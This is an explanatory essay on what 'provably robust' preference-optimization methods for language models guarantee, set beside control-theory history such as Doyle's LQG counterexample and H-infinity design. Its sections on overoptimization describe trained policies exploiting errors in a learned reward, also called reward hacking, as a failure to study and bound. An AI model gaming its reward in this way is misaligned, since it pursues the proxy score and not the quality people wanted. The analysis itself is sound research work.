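# What provable robustness in preference optimization does and does not guarantee

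## Preference optimization and the form of a robustness guarantee

Preference optimization is a stage in the training of large language models. The model writes two or more responses to the same request, people mark the one they prefer, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. People can't rate every possible response, so training relies on an estimate of their preferences learned from a limited set of comparisons. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and a model trained hard against it tends to produce responses that it overrates. Several newer methods, which their inventors call "provably robust", therefore come with theorems that limit how far training can go wrong. The protection such a theorem offers depends on which errors it allows for and which quantity it bounds.

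### Training on comparisons

A well-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text predictor GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the outputs of the resulting model. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

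Theorists work with a stripped-down version of it. A *policy*, π, is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training. For each prompt x the reference policy generates two responses, a and b, and a person labels one of them as better. Theorists suppose that a *true reward* r*(x, a) lies behind the labels, an unknown score for each response. They connect scores to labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

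P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)]))

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, people choose a 73% of the time. If a leads by three points, they choose it 95% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the percentage depends only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

To fit the reward model, the algorithm looks for the reward function r that makes the observed labels most probable under the formula above. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, a₊) − r(x, a₋)), where a₊ is the preferred response, a₋ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from that formula. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

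The next step trains the policy on the learned reward, written r̂. The usual objective includes a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

maximise E[r̂(x, a)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

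The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r̂(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a prompt with two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and let the learned reward put the first one point ahead. With β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives the first response 88% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time, and if the reward model has the order wrong, the better response has all but disappeared.

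Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula round to obtain Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) plus β log Z(x). The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss that involves only the policy:

−log σ( β log[π(a₊|x) / π_ref(a₊|x)] − β log[π(a₋|x) / π_ref(a₋|x)] )

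A single round of supervised training on the comparisons thus replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. But each policy still defines a learned reward implicitly, as β times the log ratio, and limited data cause errors in it just as they do in an explicit reward model.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while the quality it stands for falls. Measuring it is expensive because it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's gold score during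 training.

The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In one set of experiments Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses and keeping the one that the proxy rates highest. There the gold score followed the curve

R = d(p − q·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and p and q are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = p/2q and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of d inside the bracket. The KL penalty did less than one might hope. In these runs it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and did not raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

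Because the gold model is itself a neural network, the experiment shows how a proxy fails against a known target but gives little evidence of how fast human approval would fall. It does help narrow down the cause. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of gold reward on average, and the gold score would never turn down. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same constant and so ranks them all correctly. The harmful errors are those that correlate with what optimization favours. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case, in which the policy drifts out of the region that the labelled data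 cover and into one where the reward model is inaccurate.

DPO overoptimizes too. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several open models with DPO and compared each with its own starting point. The trained models' win rates rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped markedly. Other 2026 papers also measure overoptimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a gold score that peaked at 31.2% and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

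### The shape of the theorems

Guarantees against this kind of failure share a common form:

*If the truth lies in a set U and conditions A hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy is at most ε worse than a comparator policy π\*.*

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for χPO, a modification of DPO with a stronger penalty. They assume that true rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated the responses, and that the family of policies under training contains the ideal one for their objective. Under these assumptions, J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε for the trained policy π and every comparator policy π* at once, where J is the average true reward of a policy's responses. With a suitable penalty weight, ε shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes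 four times the data. ε is larger for comparators whose typical responses are rare in the data, and the coverage coefficient measures this rarity.

The set U is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of rewards or data distributions that the method protects against. Some methods define it explicitly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) includes every reward whose scores for the responses to a prompt differ from the learned ones by no more than a fixed budget. In the theorem for χPO, the set is implicit in the assumptions about r*. Either way, if the true reward or data distribution is in U, the policy does at least as well as it would under the worst member of U. If it is outside U, the policy may still do well, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect it.

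Conditions A cover everything else the proof needs, such as how the responses were collected and whether training finds the optimum of its objective. The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the training data, so δ is the chance that an unlucky sample of comparisons makes the bound fail, not the chance that a deployed model gives a bad answer. Because J is an average over prompts, the bound does not guarantee the quality of any individual answer.

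A guarantee also depends on its comparator. If the comparator is the reference policy, the guarantee means that training does not leave the model much worse than before. A guarantee against an excellent policy would mean far more, but if the data barely represent that policy, ε can exceed the whole range of the reward, and the inequality then holds for every policy.

The theorems also bound different quantities. Huang and colleagues bound the loss of true reward. Barla and colleagues study a method that combines several DPO-trained policies, and bound the gap in true reward minus the KL penalty for finite tables of prompts and responses. If this penalised gap is at most ε, the gap in true reward is at most ε + β · KL(π*, π_ref). The extra term is small when the comparator π* is near the reference policy, but can be large when it is far away. Wang and colleagues train to minimise worst-case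 *regret*, the gap between the chosen policy and the one that would have been best had the reward been known, whereas the standard approach maximises worst-case reward.

### Three meanings of "robust"

The theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Barla and colleagues both bound a quantity that includes the true reward, r*. Under their assumptions, they rule out a policy that does well on the learned reward but much worse than a well-covered comparator on the true reward, so they are guarantees against overoptimization. Other papers use the word "robust" for results in which the true reward does not appear.

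One group of results concerns the training loss. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the DPO loss under the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. They bound the distance between the policy parameters that minimise this worst-case loss on n comparisons and those that would minimise it with unlimited data. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, obtain the same rate for a method that guards against shifts in user groups, prompts and preferences together, where n is the size of the smallest group. Both results assume a simple class of policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each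 response's probability. They show that the solution to the robust training problem can be found with enough data, but not that this solution has a high true reward. Xu and colleagues list the mitigation of reward hacking, another name for overoptimization, as future work.

Other theorems prove that an algorithm converges. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) prove that a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² brings the expected worst-case loss to within a constant multiple of ε of its minimum. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) contains a comparable result for training on rankings of several responses. In both results ε measures how far the loss remains from its minimum, whereas in the theorem for χPO it measures lost reward. Mandal and colleagues also prove convergence for the step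 that trains the policy, this time with a bound on reward. Although that looks closer to a guarantee of quality, their algorithm computes the reward with the model fitted in the previous step, so any error in that model carries over.

A low loss is a poor measure of model quality in practice too. When Barla and colleagues stopped DPO where its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest, they did not get the best model from the training run.

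## Optimal controllers that had no stability margin

Control engineers found in the 1970s that a good score does not guarantee a good result. They had a method for computing the best controller for a mathematical model of a machine, and they knew that one half of the method tolerated large errors in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the complete method guaranteed no such tolerance. Its example has only two state variables, so one can calculate exactly how small an error makes the optimal controller fail.

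### Feedback and its margins

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and issues a correction, many times a second. An autopilot, for example, reads an aircraft's pitch and moves the elevator. Engineers call the controlled machine the *plant*. Each correction changes the plant's motion, which affects the next measurement and correction. If the corrections are too strong or come too late, they can amplify the error they were supposed to remove. The loop is then unstable, and the error grows until something breaks or reaches its limit.

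A plant's *gain* is how strongly it responds to a command, and designers never know it exactly. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives two examples: the mass of a flying vehicle and the insulin sensitivity of a person with diabetes. Let m be the actual gain divided by the gain in the designer's model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The *gain margin* is the range of m over which the loop stays stable. Engineers often give it in decibels, where a factor of two is about 6 dB. The *phase margin* is the largest timing error, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can absorb before it becomes unstable.

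Both margins are standard requirements. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications for piloted aircraft. The specifications require the margins because models contain errors, parts age and wear, and maintenance crews make calibration mistakes.

### The regulator's guarantee

The half of the method that did tolerate errors is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. It starts from a linear model of the plant,

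ẋ = Ax + Bu

where x is the *state*, a list of numbers such as position and velocity that describes the plant at a given moment, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The designer chooses two weights, Q and R, and looks for the commands that minimise the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The Q term penalises deviations and the R term penalises effort. The optimal rule is simple: u = −Kx, where a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives K. The rule needs an exact measurement of every number in x.

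The guarantee comes from one inequality. Send a sine wave of frequency ω once around the loop, and it returns with a different size and timing. The complex number L(jω) records both changes. A loop with L = −1 at some frequency is on the edge of instability, because the wave then sustains itself. Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979), in *Optimal Linear Control*, the final report of a Honeywell research programme, give the property that every optimal regulator with one input has:

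|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

In other words, L is always at least 1 away from the point −1. Let the actual gain be m, so that the loop's response becomes mL. Stability can change only if mL passes through −1, which means L = −1/m. For every m above ½, the point −1/m is less than 1 away from −1, where L cannot be. The gain can therefore fall by half or rise without limit. For timing errors, take a frequency at which L has size 1. L and −1 then both lie on the unit circle, at least one radius apart, so they are separated by at least 60 degrees.

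Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, credit the inequality to Rudolf Kalman. Safonov and Fan (1997) report in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* that P. K. Wong, an MIT master's student, extended the gain result in 1975 to plants with several inputs whose gains change at the same time. Safonov and Athans then showed that such a regulator also tolerates phase errors of up to 60 degrees in every input at once. Together these results guarantee the margins engineers usually cite, 6 dB of gain reduction and 60 degrees of phase.

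Like the theorems for preference optimization, this guarantee has an uncertainty set and conditions. The set consists of gain and phase errors at the plant's input. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) require positive weights and a cost without products of state and command. With several inputs, the guarantee also depends on the form of R, and Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example of a regulator whose gain margin nearly vanishes. The hardest condition to meet in practice is exact measurement of the whole state.

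### Adding the Kalman filter

Few plants meet that condition. In the laboratory experiments MIT describes, a magnetic levitation rig measures two of its three state variables, a propeller arm measures only its angle, and all the measurements are noisy.

The *Kalman filter* estimates the rest. It runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, gives it the same commands, and compares its predicted measurement with the sensor's. It then adjusts its estimate of the state by a fixed multiple of the difference. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian with known intensity, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error.

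Applying the regulator's rule to the filter's estimate, u = −Kx̂, gives the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller. By the separation principle, a designer can compute the regulator and the filter independently, and the combination still has the lowest possible average cost. Engineers had some reason to expect the LQG controller to be robust as well, because the filter alone has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees (UC Berkeley lecture slides, 2016).

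Early applications were disappointing. Safonov and Fan recall a classified study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine, in which the simulated vessel unexpectedly surfaced in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that designs based on "pure" theory needed pragmatic modification. Safonov and Fan attribute both results to neglected stability margins, a concept missing from the optimal control theory of the time.

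### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle considered this plant:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The sensor measures only x₁, giving the reading y. The disturbance w has intensity σ (not the logistic function here), and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The designer assumes that m = 1 and chooses the controller to minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

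Both halves of the design have exact solutions. The regulator's command is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter corrects each of its two estimates by d(y − x̂₁), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The two states and two estimates together form a system of four linear equations. Its stability depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree four, all of which must have negative real parts. That is possible only if every coefficient is positive, and the actual gain m enters just two of them:

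1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 10 and df = 100. The inequality for the constant term becomes m < 1.01, so a gain more than 1% too high destabilises the loop. The inequality for the linear term becomes m > 0.92. But positive coefficients are necessary, not sufficient, for stability. The complete test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, gives a lower limit of about 0.93.

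If both states were measured, the polynomial for the same regulator would be s² + (fm − 2)s + 1, which is stable for every gain m above 2/f. With f = 10, that is any gain above 0.2. When the regulator works from estimates instead, it is stable only for gains between 0.93 and 1.01.

The upper margin shrinks toward zero as either q or σ grows. Small values don't help much, because f and d are always greater than 4, which keeps the upper gain limit below 1 + 1/16, or 1.0625. With q and σ close to zero, the condition on the linear term would allow gains down to 0.875, but the complete test allows them only down to 0.924. No choice of weights gives this plant a margin that an engineer would accept. Doyle's three-word abstract, "There are none," states that optimal controllers of this kind have no guaranteed margins.

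Designers raised q relative to the penalty on control, and assumed more noise in the filter design, to make controllers less sensitive to errors. Doyle pointed out that both made the controller in this example more sensitive. He also noted that similar examples can be built from plants that are stable without any control.

### Why optimality did not help

The LQG cost is an average over random disturbances and sensor noise, computed only for a plant that matches the model exactly (m = 1). Two controllers with equal cost at m = 1 therefore rank equally, even if one fails at m = 1.01 and the other works at m = 2. A controller with a slightly lower cost ranks higher, however little error in m it tolerates.

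In Doyle's example, the instability arises through the filter, whose model predicts the effect of every command by assuming that m = 1. If the true gain is 1% higher, the predictions are wrong by an amount proportional to the controller's commands. The filter cannot distinguish this error from noise, so it adjusts the estimate, which changes the next command and produces a new error. The polynomial multiplies the 1% mismatch by df = 100, which is just enough to cancel the constant term of 1.

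Assuming more process noise in the design is not a substitute for modeling gain error. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that process noise is an external input to the loop, while a gain error changes the loop itself. That is why the margins in Doyle's example shrink as the assumed noise grows.

Preference training shares part of this structure. The policy is optimised for a learned reward, which is an estimate, and the usual objective does not account for how the policy would perform if the reward were slightly different. But an LQG controller fails because errors feed back and grow over time, and a reward model's error in scoring a response does not start a comparable physical process. Doyle's example shows that an optimum need not have any margin, but not how often trained language models lack one.

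### Restoring the margin

Doyle suggested a remedy at the end of his paper: design the filter for *fictitious noise*, disturbances that the real plant does not experience. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned the idea into a procedure that engineers now call *loop transfer recovery*. Harvey and colleagues give the formula. If Q₀ is the actual intensity of the process noise, the designer computes the filter as if it were

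Q₀ + ρ²BVBᵀ

where V is any positive definite matrix and B is the matrix through which commands enter the plant. As ρ grows, the margins of the complete controller approach those of the regulator with full measurement.

The direction of the added noise matters because a wrong gain has the same effect on the plant as an extra push at the point where commands enter. A filter designed for large pushes at that point relies less on its prediction of the command's effect and more on the sensor. Its estimates are less accurate than they could be, because the real disturbances are smaller than the design assumes.

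Doyle's own plant shows the effect. In it, w disturbs both states equally, but the command acts only on x₂. If the filter design assumes noise on x₂ alone, the stable ranges with q = 1 are as follows.

| Controller | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain |
|---|---|---|
| LQG, noise on both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| LQG, noise on both states, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 |
| LQG, noise on x₂ only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
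| LQG, noise on x₂ only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| LQG, noise on x₂ only, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 |
| Regulator with both states measured | 0.47 | no limit |

With σ = 10¹² on x₂, the phase margin also recovers to 61 degrees, compared with 62 for the regulator. Spreading the same intensity over both states nearly eliminates the upper margin.

### How rare is the problem?

One reply to Doyle is that competent engineers avoid such designs. LQG is still used within model predictive control, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step and is common in industry, and people seldom mention vanishing margins there. Perhaps sensible weights make the problem rare. Doyle's noise model is also unusual, since it assumes a single disturbance that affects both states equally. Engineers more often assume a disturbance at the plant's input or independent disturbances on each state.

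The table supports this reply only in part. A more natural noise model made full recovery possible, but at the ordinary setting σ = 1 the loop still failed when the gain was 8% too high. The good margins came from noise intensities of a million or more, which nobody would get by measuring real disturbances. A designer has to know about the problem and choose the noise to fix it. The plant is not especially hard to control. A conventional PID controller, which combines the error with its integral and derivative, can be tuned by a standard rule to keep the plant stable at every gain above 0.33, with a phase margin of 46 degrees. Many stability proofs for model predictive control assume that the state is measured exactly, so they leave out the part of the loop where the problem arose.

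Optimal controllers can also be fragile in models that more closely resemble real machines. Venkataraman and Seiler examined a simplified model of a flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion and a faster, lightly damped vibration. Its LQG controller had a symmetric disk margin of 1.0091, so it was guaranteed to tolerate gain errors of only about 0.9%. These examples don't show how common the problem is across industry, and a survey of deployed controllers would be better evidence of that than more examples.

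However common poor margins are in LQG designs, the method carries no general guarantee, so Doyle concluded that its users must check the margins of each design, as users of older methods always had. Lecture notes from MIT (2010) still teach that because the mathematics produces a controller quickly, the engineer should spend the time saved on finding out whether it is a good one. Two decades later, in *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) was harsher about the regulator's guarantee as well, writing that it had been "of no practical value" and calling the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

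In *At least it's an ethos?*, a post that accompanies a graduate course on feedback and learning, Recht (2026) calls the regulator's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because they disappear once the controller has to deal rationally with uncertain measurements. In Recht's view, optimisation is a handy framework for tuning a design, but real robustness comes from engineering experience and from years of simulation and pilot programmes. The counterexample supports the first half of that view by proving that an optimal controller may have no margin. It gives less support to the second half, because loop transfer recovery is also mathematics, and it restored the margin almost completely on this plant.

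### Learning a fragile controller from data

In Doyle's example, the designer's model is correct except for one number. A system that learns from data must either estimate the model or search for a controller directly. Venkataraman and Seiler tried the direct search on a version of Doyle's example with time steps of 0.1 seconds and with q and σ both set to 1,000. The optimal LQG controller for this version is stable for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They used reinforcement learning to search for a controller with four parameters, starting from 30,000 random settings and improving each by gradient ascent. The best controller they found had an LQG cost 8.3% above the optimum and was stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109. This range is slightly wider, but a 1.1% increase in gain would still have destabilised the controller. They computed the expected cost and its gradient exactly instead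 of estimating them from simulated runs, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result.

To fix this, they randomly varied the plant's gain during training by up to 10, 20, 30 or 40%. Larger variations gave larger margins but worse performance. Unlike fictitious noise, this method needs no formula for the plant, but the designer still has to decide in advance that the gain is what might be wrong.

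Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, ask how much data any method needs. Their learner receives N recorded runs of a plant with an unknown parameter and must produce a linear controller. They measure its *excess cost*, the amount by which its average cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true plant. For a single unknown parameter, their lower bound is

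excess cost ≥ H / (4·N·I)

I is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one run provides about the parameter. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses a slightly wrong parameter value. The bound applies to the average over possible datasets for the least favourable plant in a small neighbourhood of the one under study. It holds for every learning algorithm once N is large enough. With less data, a fixed robust controller that ignores the recordings may do better than one learned from them. With plenty of data, the obvious method of estimating the parameter and designing as if the estimate were exact comes within a factor of two of the bound.

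Lee and colleagues apply the result to a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example, in which the unknown parameter is the plant's gain. One number, s, sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As s falls, the optimal value of the objective and the information per run both approach constants, but H grows like 2048·s^(−3/2). If s falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs 1,000 times as much data to get equally close to the optimal value. Better sensors and a smaller penalty on control effort make the controller harder to learn because the optimal design becomes more aggressive. H grows at the same rate for a plant that is stable without control. If the learner can measure the whole state, H grows only like s^(−1/2), and the same change in s requires 10 times as much data. Even then, the regulator's upper gain margin in discrete time also shrinks towards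 zero with s, so the classical guarantee holds only in continuous time.

In another example from Lee and colleagues, the two difficulties compound. As a sensor setting increases, H grows in proportion to it and the information per run falls with its square, so the amount of data required grows with its cube. The optimal cost stays near 28 and so does not reveal the problem. They concede that their version of Doyle's plant is contrived, but add that similar sensitivities appear in real systems that respond strongly to some combinations of commands and weakly to others.

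All these figures assume that the true plant belongs to the family of models being fitted. To test what happens when it does not, Lee and colleagues let the learner estimate one entry of the vector that describes how commands act on the plant, and fixed the other entry at 1 + ε when its true value was 1. As data accumulate, the estimate of the free entry converges to the truth, but the excess cost levels off at an amount proportional to ε²H, which more data cannot reduce. Because H grows without bound as s falls, even a tiny ε can make the excess cost arbitrarily large. Fictitious noise would help here too, but it would worsen performance somewhat when data are abundant and the model is right. Lee and colleagues consider this fragility a reason to explore other objectives, including H-infinity design, which minimises a worst-case measure of error instead of an average.

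## Worst-case control: what it secured and what it cost

The optimal controllers in Doyle's 1978 example failed because their design assumed an exact model. During the 1980s control engineers developed methods in which the designer specifies how wrong the model may be and looks for the controller that performs best in the worst case. The best known of these methods, *H-infinity* (H∞) control, guarantees stability for every plant in a stated set. The guarantee does not cover plants outside that set, and when the model is right, H∞ controllers usually perform worse than controllers designed for that exact model.

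### Model error as an unknown block

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe the actual plant P as a known model P₀ with an unknown part attached:

P = (1 + W·Δ)·P₀, where |Δ(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

The designer chooses W, which sets the largest relative error allowed in the model at each frequency. In one example, W is 0.05 at low frequencies, where the model is good, and approaches 5 at very high frequencies, where it is useless. The block Δ can be any stable system within its bound, and the designer doesn't need to say how probable each one is.

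To test a controller, one gathers everything known (the model, the controller and W) into a single system M, connected in a loop with Δ. Here M has size |W·L/(1 + L)|, where L is again the change in a signal after one trip around the loop. The *small-gain theorem* guarantees stability if

|M(jω)| · |Δ(jω)| < 1 at every frequency

Suppose the model may be off by up to 20% and |L/(1 + L)| never exceeds 4. Then |M| is at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so a signal loses at least a fifth of its size each time it passes through M and Δ, and dies out. If |L/(1 + L)| instead peaked at 6, |M| would reach 1.2, and some error within the 20% bound would destabilise the loop.

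The H-infinity norm of a system is its largest amplification over all frequencies. In H-infinity design, the engineer chooses the controller that minimizes this norm, which lets the loop tolerate the largest Δ.

Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, explains the same kind of design as a game. The designer picks the command u to minimise the following quantity, and an adversary picks the disturbance w to maximise it:

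∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²·wᵀw) dt

The game's objective is the regulator's cost minus γ² times the disturbance energy. If the game has a solution, the cost of a run that starts at rest is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, for any disturbance. The solution comes from the regulator's Riccati equation with one extra term. The designer lowers γ until the equation no longer has an acceptable solution. If γ is very large, the penalty outweighs anything the adversary could gain from a disturbance, and the result is the ordinary regulator.

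Tedrake points out that worst-case control has a practical advantage, since it may be easier to promise that a drone will not crash in gusts below 35 miles an hour than to estimate the probability of every gust. But a controller built for the worst case can be needlessly cautious the rest of the time.

### Several small errors instead of one large one

Most machines have several sources of error in different places. A crude way to cover them all is to use a single large block Δ, in which every error signal can affect every other part of the loop. This block allows errors that cannot occur, and Dahleh and colleagues call the small-gain condition "far from necessary" when the errors are separate.

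In a feedback loop with two separate blocks, each with its own error, a signal from block 2 reaches block 1 multiplied by 5, and a signal from block 1 reaches block 2 multiplied by 0.05. One trip through both blocks multiplies a signal by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, times the sizes of the two errors, so the loop is stable as long as both errors are below 2. The small-gain test uses only the largest amplification, 5, and guarantees stability only for errors below 0.2. An error of 0.2 would destabilise the loop if it led straight from the input of block 1 to the output of block 2, but no such path exists because the blocks are in different parts of the machine.

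The *structured singular value*, μ, leaves out the impossible errors. It is one divided by the size of the smallest error that has the right structure and destabilises the loop. In the example μ is 0.5, while the small-gain test in effect uses 5. *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982) introduced the theory behind μ. For up to three blocks of the kind described here, engineers can compute μ exactly by rescaling the signals that pass between the blocks. With more blocks they can generally compute only an upper bound, which brings back some of the excess caution. The same happens when the calculation treats an uncertain but fixed number, such as a mass, as an arbitrary dynamic system.

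### Bode's integral and the X-29

A controller should also suppress disturbances. At each frequency, feedback multiplies the size of a disturbance by |S|, where S = 1/(1 + L) is the *sensitivity function*. An |S| of 0.1 cuts the disturbance to a tenth, while an |S| of 2 doubles it. Tolerating model error requires a small L/(1 + L), which equals 1 − S, so no controller can make both S and L/(1 + L) small at the same frequency. Designers therefore suppress disturbances at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and guard against model error at high frequencies.

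They also pay for the suppression at other frequencies. Hendrik Bode found that

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · (p₁ + p₂ + …)

where each p is the growth rate of an unstable motion of the open loop, one that grows like e^(pt) without feedback. If there are none, the right-hand side is zero, and any reduction of ln|S| at some frequencies requires an equal increase at others. With an unstable plant the increase has to be larger than the reduction. The formula holds for every linear controller that stabilises the plant, provided that L falls off fast enough at high frequencies. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never gets rid of any.

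In principle, one could spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody would notice it. Stein objects that this requires precise control of L over the whole range, and no hardware responds predictably beyond a certain frequency, which he calls the *available bandwidth*.

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, ran into this limit. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to improve its efficiency, which made it highly unstable at subsonic speeds. At subsonic speeds, p reached 6 per second, so an uncorrected pitch error doubled every 0.12 seconds. Flying the aircraft by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good control up to 3 radians per second.

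Suppose that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to ω₁ = 3, stays at its peak until ω_a = 40 and then returns to 1. Bode's integral then fixes the height of the peak. Zheng (2022), in *Fundamental Limits (II)*, gives the formula:

peak = exp[(πp + ω₁)/ω_a] = exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73

For a stable aircraft with the same hardware, the peak would be 1.08. A peak of 1.73 corresponds to a phase margin of about 34 degrees, and Stein's best loop of this kind reached 35. Military specifications required 45, which by the same formula would have needed about twice the available bandwidth. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. Its flight test results closely matched the calculation, and it completed 374 flights without incident.

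The teams had started with formal design tools, which Stein complains hid the limit until late in the project. A worst-case method can find the best compromise for a given plant, but it cannot beat a limit that applies to every controller. Doyle, Packard and colleagues (2014) ask in the workshop slides *40 years of robust control* whether anything can have guaranteed margins, and answer "No, not in general", because the margins depend on the plant.

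### The cost when the model is right

Worst-case design also leads a controller to make unnecessary corrections when there is no adversary. For example, in the single-state plant ẋ = u + w with Q = R = 1, the solution of Tedrake's game is u = −Kx, where K = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²).

| γ | K | Worst-case amplification | Average cost under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (ordinary regulator) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
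| 2 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.08 | 1.41 |

The first reduction in worst-case amplification raises the average cost by 1%, and the next raises it by another 39%. The average cost grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derive a general bound for controllers that measure the whole state. They design a controller against a mixture of random noise and an adversary, run it with the noise alone, and compare its average cost with that of the ordinary regulator. The excess is at most of order

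σ_w² · γ⁻⁴ · ν⁻¹

Here σ_w² is the variance of the random noise. As in the game, a smaller γ means more protection. Halving γ multiplies the bound by 16, as long as γ stays well above the smallest value for which the game has a solution. In the one-state example, the excess cost is close to 1/(8γ⁴) for large γ, so halving γ also multiplies it by about 16.

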